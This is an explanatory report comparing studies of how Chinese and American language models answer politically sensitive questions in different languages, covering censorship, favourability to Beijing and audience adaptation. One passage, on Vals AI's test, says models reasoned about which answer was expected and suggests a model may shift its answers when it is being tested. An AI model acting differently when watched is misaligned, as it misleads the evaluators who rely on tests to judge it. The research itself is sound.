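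Favourability ratings can show a gap that refusals don't. In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o's ratings varied between languages in a very similar way, although it rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek.

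OpenAI does not train its models to satisfy Chinese regulators, so the similar pattern suggests that training text causes at least part of the language gap in favourability. DeepSeek's higher scores for Xi are an origin gap, which developers' controls could explain, and its written reasoning gives some support for that. In one case it wrote that it must avoid commenting on Xi's domestic policies, then gave an answer that "resolutely" supported his leadership. This suggests that training had made the model cautious about Xi, though a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it was trained.

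### What changed between DeepSeek's releases

Colville attributes the fall in DeepSeek's complete answers in Chinese to post-training, because the models share the same pre-training. Other sources support that premise. *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (Zhitong Finance, 2025) reports DeepSeek's announcement that R1-0528 still uses the V3 base model of December 2024, with more computing power spent on post-training. NVIDIA (2025) also lists the V3 base in its description of R1-0528.

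A service filter is a poor alternative explanation, because most of R1-0528's Chinese answers were evasive statements of the official position, and the filters that Ablove and colleagues studied block or delete text rather than write it. The base model may still have learned the slogans from state media during pre-training, and post-training could then have taught R1-0528 to use them whenever a question was sensitive.

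DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 was more evasive than the original, and the China Media Project suspects political pressure. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met China's premier on 20 January and attended a symposium chaired by Xi in mid-February. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting the company's model for their services. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but in SpeechMap's test the share of complete answers in Chinese had already fallen from 52% to 30% with the January release of R1, before DeepSeek became internationally famous.

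If DeepSeek had taught the model its new answers mainly through Chinese examples, that could explain why its English answers stayed open, but it would not so easily explain the sharp fall in openness in Finnish, since the company had little reason to write political examples in that language.

### Two tests that disagree

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders concluded in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that changing the language does not help users avoid censorship. It gave the chatbots DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official statements as questions in Mandarin.

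In April 2026, CEIAS found a large gap between Chinese models' English and Mandarin answers. It asked four models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, on subjects from food to human rights, and analysed questions about Taiwan separately. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how far material about China or its official positions had displaced discussion of the country asked about. On the ten most sensitive topics, 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers scored 2 or 3.

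The models behind this average differed widely. The share rose from 41% to 83% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from 35% to 75% for DeepSeek V3.2, and from 8% to 62% for Zhipu's GLM-5. For Qwen 3.5 it was about 14% in both languages, and one question, on each country's policy towards Taiwan, accounts for more than half of the English figure. Reporters Without Borders did not test Kimi or GLM, and neither test found a language gap in Qwen. The two tests therefore directly conflict only over DeepSeek, and they used different versions of it.

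The subject of the questions may explain much of the conflict. Reporters Without Borders asked mainly about China, and a model that censors almost everything on that subject in English has little room to become stricter in Chinese. CEIAS's results show the same effect. The share rose less on policy towards Taiwan, from 71% in English to 95% in Mandarin, than on how other countries treat their political opposition, where it rose from 23% to 65%.

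The two groups also accessed the models differently. Reporters Without Borders used the companies' chatbots, and saw DeepSeek's chatbot delete an entire answer as Liu Xiaobo's name began to appear. Filters that block at similar rates in every language can hide language differences in the underlying model. The group had also set its accounts to Simplified Chinese, which may have affected the answers to questions in other languages. CEIAS used OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to models hosted by various companies. Those companies may add their own instructions or run modified versions of the models.

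CEIAS's evidence is stronger on the size of the gap, because Reporters Without Borders gives no figures by language. DW also found that DeepSeek's chatbot discussed Ai Weiwei at length in English but not in Chinese, which shows that the answers were not always alike. But CEIAS translated its questions by machine, asked each one only once, and ran the Mandarin test almost four weeks after the English one. A change of host between the tests could have altered one model's answers, but it is unlikely to have pushed three models so far in the same direction.

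A model can also refuse about equally often in both languages but on different subjects. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, all based on Wikipedia articles. The English refusals were more often about freedom of speech and liberalism in China, and the Chinese refusals were more often about suffering under communist rule. Most Wikipedia articles are harmless, so these low overall rates cannot rule out a larger gap between the languages on sensitive subjects.

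Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese in one test. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in English and Traditional Chinese. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's terms. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, Qwen 2.5 passed three in Chinese and two in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, suggests that the companies deliberately trained the models to spread Beijing's position to foreigners.

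Ten questions are too few to support that. Even if DeepSeek's four extra passes in Chinese were the only differences between the languages, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. The scoring also failed any answer containing phrases such as "One China principle", even if the model was only describing Beijing's claim. Ko used Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan, so the result is weak evidence of how the models treat mainland users. A larger test in Simplified Chinese that found the same pattern would be strong evidence against the view that companies censor most strictly in the language of their users at home.

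## The views that training carries over poorly between languages or that models guess who is asking

A language gap could also arise without anyone setting out to censor Chinese more heavily. Developers may train models mostly in English to handle provocative requests, and that training may carry over only partly to Chinese. Models may also infer a user's country from the language of the question and adjust their answers to suit. Both explanations could apply to American models as well as Chinese ones.

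### Openness learned in English

xlr8harder called the uneven compliance in the March 2025 test a "generalization failure". A model generalises when it applies what it learned from its training examples to new cases. If most examples of a full answer to a provocative request are in English, a model may learn to write critical essays in English but not in Chinese. xlr8harder added, as TechCrunch reported, that censorship of Chinese political speech probably makes the failure worse. The explanation therefore overlaps with the one about training text, but it would leave some gap even if the Chinese web were free.

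If training carries over poorly between languages, American models should have a gap too, other languages with little post-training should resemble Chinese, and more Chinese examples should narrow the gap. Claude's lower compliance in Chinese and the sharp fall in DeepSeek R1-0528's open answers in Finnish fit this view, but Qwen3's results don't. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), SpeechMap found that Qwen3's censorship was most thorough in Chinese, present in English and only patchy in Finnish. If openness had failed to carry over from English, Qwen3 should have censored more in Finnish than in English. It seems more likely that the restrictions failed to carry over to Finnish.

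Restrictions, like openness, can fail to carry over between languages. Chris Russell, who studies AI policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, told TechCrunch that methods for building safeguards do not work equally well in every language, so a request that fails in one may succeed in another. Qwen 2 may be an early example. Leonard Lin found that it refused the same questions over 80% less often in Chinese than in English, in tests quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog.

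Poor carry-over can therefore produce a gap in either direction, depending on what a developer taught the model and in which language. Russell also pointed out that uneven safeguards let companies enforce different behaviour in each language. A company that notices its model is more open in English might leave it that way, and outsiders could not easily tell that choice from an oversight.

Figures from Bladon and Bent allow a rough test. They asked seven small models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. They measured favourability to China in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour and +3 means about 20 to 1.

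Post-training raised Qwen 2.5's score by 3.06 in English, but the reported figures imply a rise of only about 1.9 in Chinese. It made Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4 less favourable to China, and the change was again smaller in Chinese, by 0.63 and 0.48. All three results fit the idea that post-training carries over only partly between languages. But Llama and Gemma ended up more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, while Qwen ended up less favourable. If a company trains its model towards Beijing's position and the training works best in English, poor carry-over should make the Chinese answers freer, which is the opposite of the usual gap.

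Bladon and Bent attribute Qwen's result to saturation, meaning its English score was already too high for a Chinese prompt to raise it. That could explain why the score didn't rise in Chinese, but not why it fell by a full point. The other models were less consistent. In Baichuan 2 and Yi 1.5, post-training had small effects that changed direction between the languages. Across all seven models, post-training did not reliably increase the effect of a Chinese prompt. Chance alone would produce an average difference as large as the one they found about two-thirds of the time. Bladon and Bent also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where a Chinese company has the most reason to train for particular answers.

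### The case of R1 1776

R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek's R1, comes closer to the behaviour that xlr8harder was trying to explain. xlr8harder found that it refused many of the requests in Chinese, even though Perplexity had retrained it on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 such subjects. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company then retrained the model on 40,000 user prompts on such subjects, in several languages, with factual answers. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, also in several languages, and presents the model as free of Communist Party censorship.

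This is what the carry-over explanation predicts if most of the 40,000 prompts were in English. They probably were, since Perplexity is an American service and Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* says the prompts came from consenting users. But Perplexity describes the prompts only as multilingual, and its model card does not break down the test results by language. If many of the prompts were in Chinese, the refusals would instead suggest that DeepSeek's restrictions were harder to remove in that language.

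The case shows that a company can retrain a model to answer censored questions, test it in several languages, and still leave many refusals in Chinese. It can't show that the gap in the original R1 arose the same way. DeepSeek may have trained R1 more strictly in Chinese, so that the same amount of retraining removed less of the censorship there. TechCrunch also gives no refusal rates for R1 and R1 1776 on the same Chinese requests. R1 1776 may have refused far fewer than R1, in which case the retraining carried over quite well but not completely.

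### Answers that suit the user's country

A model can pick up clues about its user without anyone designing it to. Most people who wrote the Simplified Chinese text in its training data live in mainland China, and they write about politics differently from Americans. A model that has learned this pattern might answer a Chinese question from a mainland point of view, even if it has also learned the facts it would give in English. R1-0528 tends to answer Chinese questions about foreign politics like a foreign ministry spokesman, which would fit this explanation.

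Vals AI, a company that tests language models, looked for this effect in current models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports how Chinese, American and other models answered hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The questions covered facts, opinions and how governments ought to behave, and the models answered in their own words. Vals AI used English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and its language comparison shows 25 models, ten of them Chinese and eleven American.

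Each model received a score from -1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or sided with government authority. Mixed answers scored zero.

Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov says the results support Waight and colleagues' finding about countries with little press freedom. The Chinese models varied widely, however. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the evidence.

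DeepSeek's scores are harder to interpret because its latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. Vals AI's charts let readers count a refusal as zero or +1, or leave it out. If a model criticises the government in English and refuses in Chinese, counting the refusal as zero makes its Chinese answers look more pro-China, even though the model has said nothing in the government's favour.

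Someone writing in Traditional Chinese is probably from Taiwan or Hong Kong, so if the language gap came mainly from models adapting to the user's likely country, their answers should differ considerably between Traditional and Simplified Chinese. Vals AI found that answers in Simplified Chinese were consistently more pro-China, but only slightly.

The difference between the scripts was much larger in an earlier version of the test, and that version's multiple-choice format may have contributed. When Vals AI forced models to answer its questions with yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about which answer was expected. A model that adjusts its answers to the person asking may also adjust them when it is being tested, which would make tests a less reliable guide to what ordinary users see.

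### Stating the country outright

Vals AI also tested directly whether models adjust their answers to who they think is asking. It kept the questions the same but added a system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the user's question, saying that the model was deployed inside a company. The company's location varied between the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan and an unspecified place. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States, and mentioning a US company generally reduced the pro-China lean.

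The experiment shows that information about a model's surroundings can change its political answers. Ozerov also cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models internally represent traits such as the user's gender and education, and that altering this representation changes the answers. Together these results make the audience explanation plausible, but they do not show that it accounts for most of the language gap.

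Stating a country gives a model much more information than the language does, because people write in English all over the world and many Chinese speakers live outside mainland China. The prompt also described a company rather than a user. A model working for a company in mainland China might follow Chinese law or protect the company, whoever is asking. Most models answered differently in the two languages, but only some changed their answers with the stated country. Training text could also explain both effects, if mentioning mainland China makes a model more likely to reproduce the official phrases that often appear alongside it.

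If asking in Chinese changes the answer only by suggesting that a Chinese person is involved, the language should stop mattering once the prompt states the nationality. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this, although it covers moral values rather than censorship. The researchers gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models in both languages. They told each model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or didn't mention nationality. They then used cosine similarity to compare the answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries.

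Matching the language to the people's country raised the similarity by 0.017 on one survey and 0.042 on the other. Matching the stated nationality raised it by 0.014 and 0.038. Both effects were small and nearly equal, but they added together. Language still made a difference when the prompt stated a nationality, so it must do more than suggest one. However, the prompt assigned the nationality to the model, not the user, and findings from questions about loyalty or divorce may not apply to questions about Xi.

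Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) found in *Poli-Bias* that stating the user's nationality had little consistent effect on models' answers. They asked seven models legal questions about invented conflicts between countries, and introduced the user as a law student from either the attacking country or its target. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.12 on an index from -1 to +1, where +1 means every answer shifted towards the user's country. Only the largest Qwen model's score, 0.12, was statistically significant. Many individual answers changed, but often away from the user's country. The questions covered international law in many different conflicts, so models might still adapt more to a Chinese user who asks about the Communist Party.

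Changing the language does not always change the answers much. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that translating prompts about disputes, including ones between China and the United States, into Russian, French and Simplified Chinese changed the answers only marginally.

DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine fit the audience explanation better. Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war, in an audit described by StopFake. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. A model that adapts to a reader in Russia might do this, but so might one that learned its Russian from Russian state media. DeepSeek R1-0528's Finnish answers are harder to explain by audience, since a reader in Finland would hardly expect the Chinese government's position.

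### Whether the answers should differ

Some difference between languages may be desirable. Maarten Sap, a research scientist at the nonprofit institute Ai2, told TechCrunch that the field still has to decide whether models should be "cross-lingually aligned", giving the same answers in every language, or "culturally competent". A culturally competent model might use the names for events that local readers know, or recognise indirect criticism of the government. It could do both and still mention the killings when asked about Tiananmen in Chinese.

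Sap also doubts that prompting a model in a culture's own language makes it more aware of that culture. The survey results support that doubt. All the models that Haslett and colleagues tested, including the Chinese ones, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese reduced that tendency only slightly. A model that becomes more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese has not necessarily moved closer to the views of Chinese people.
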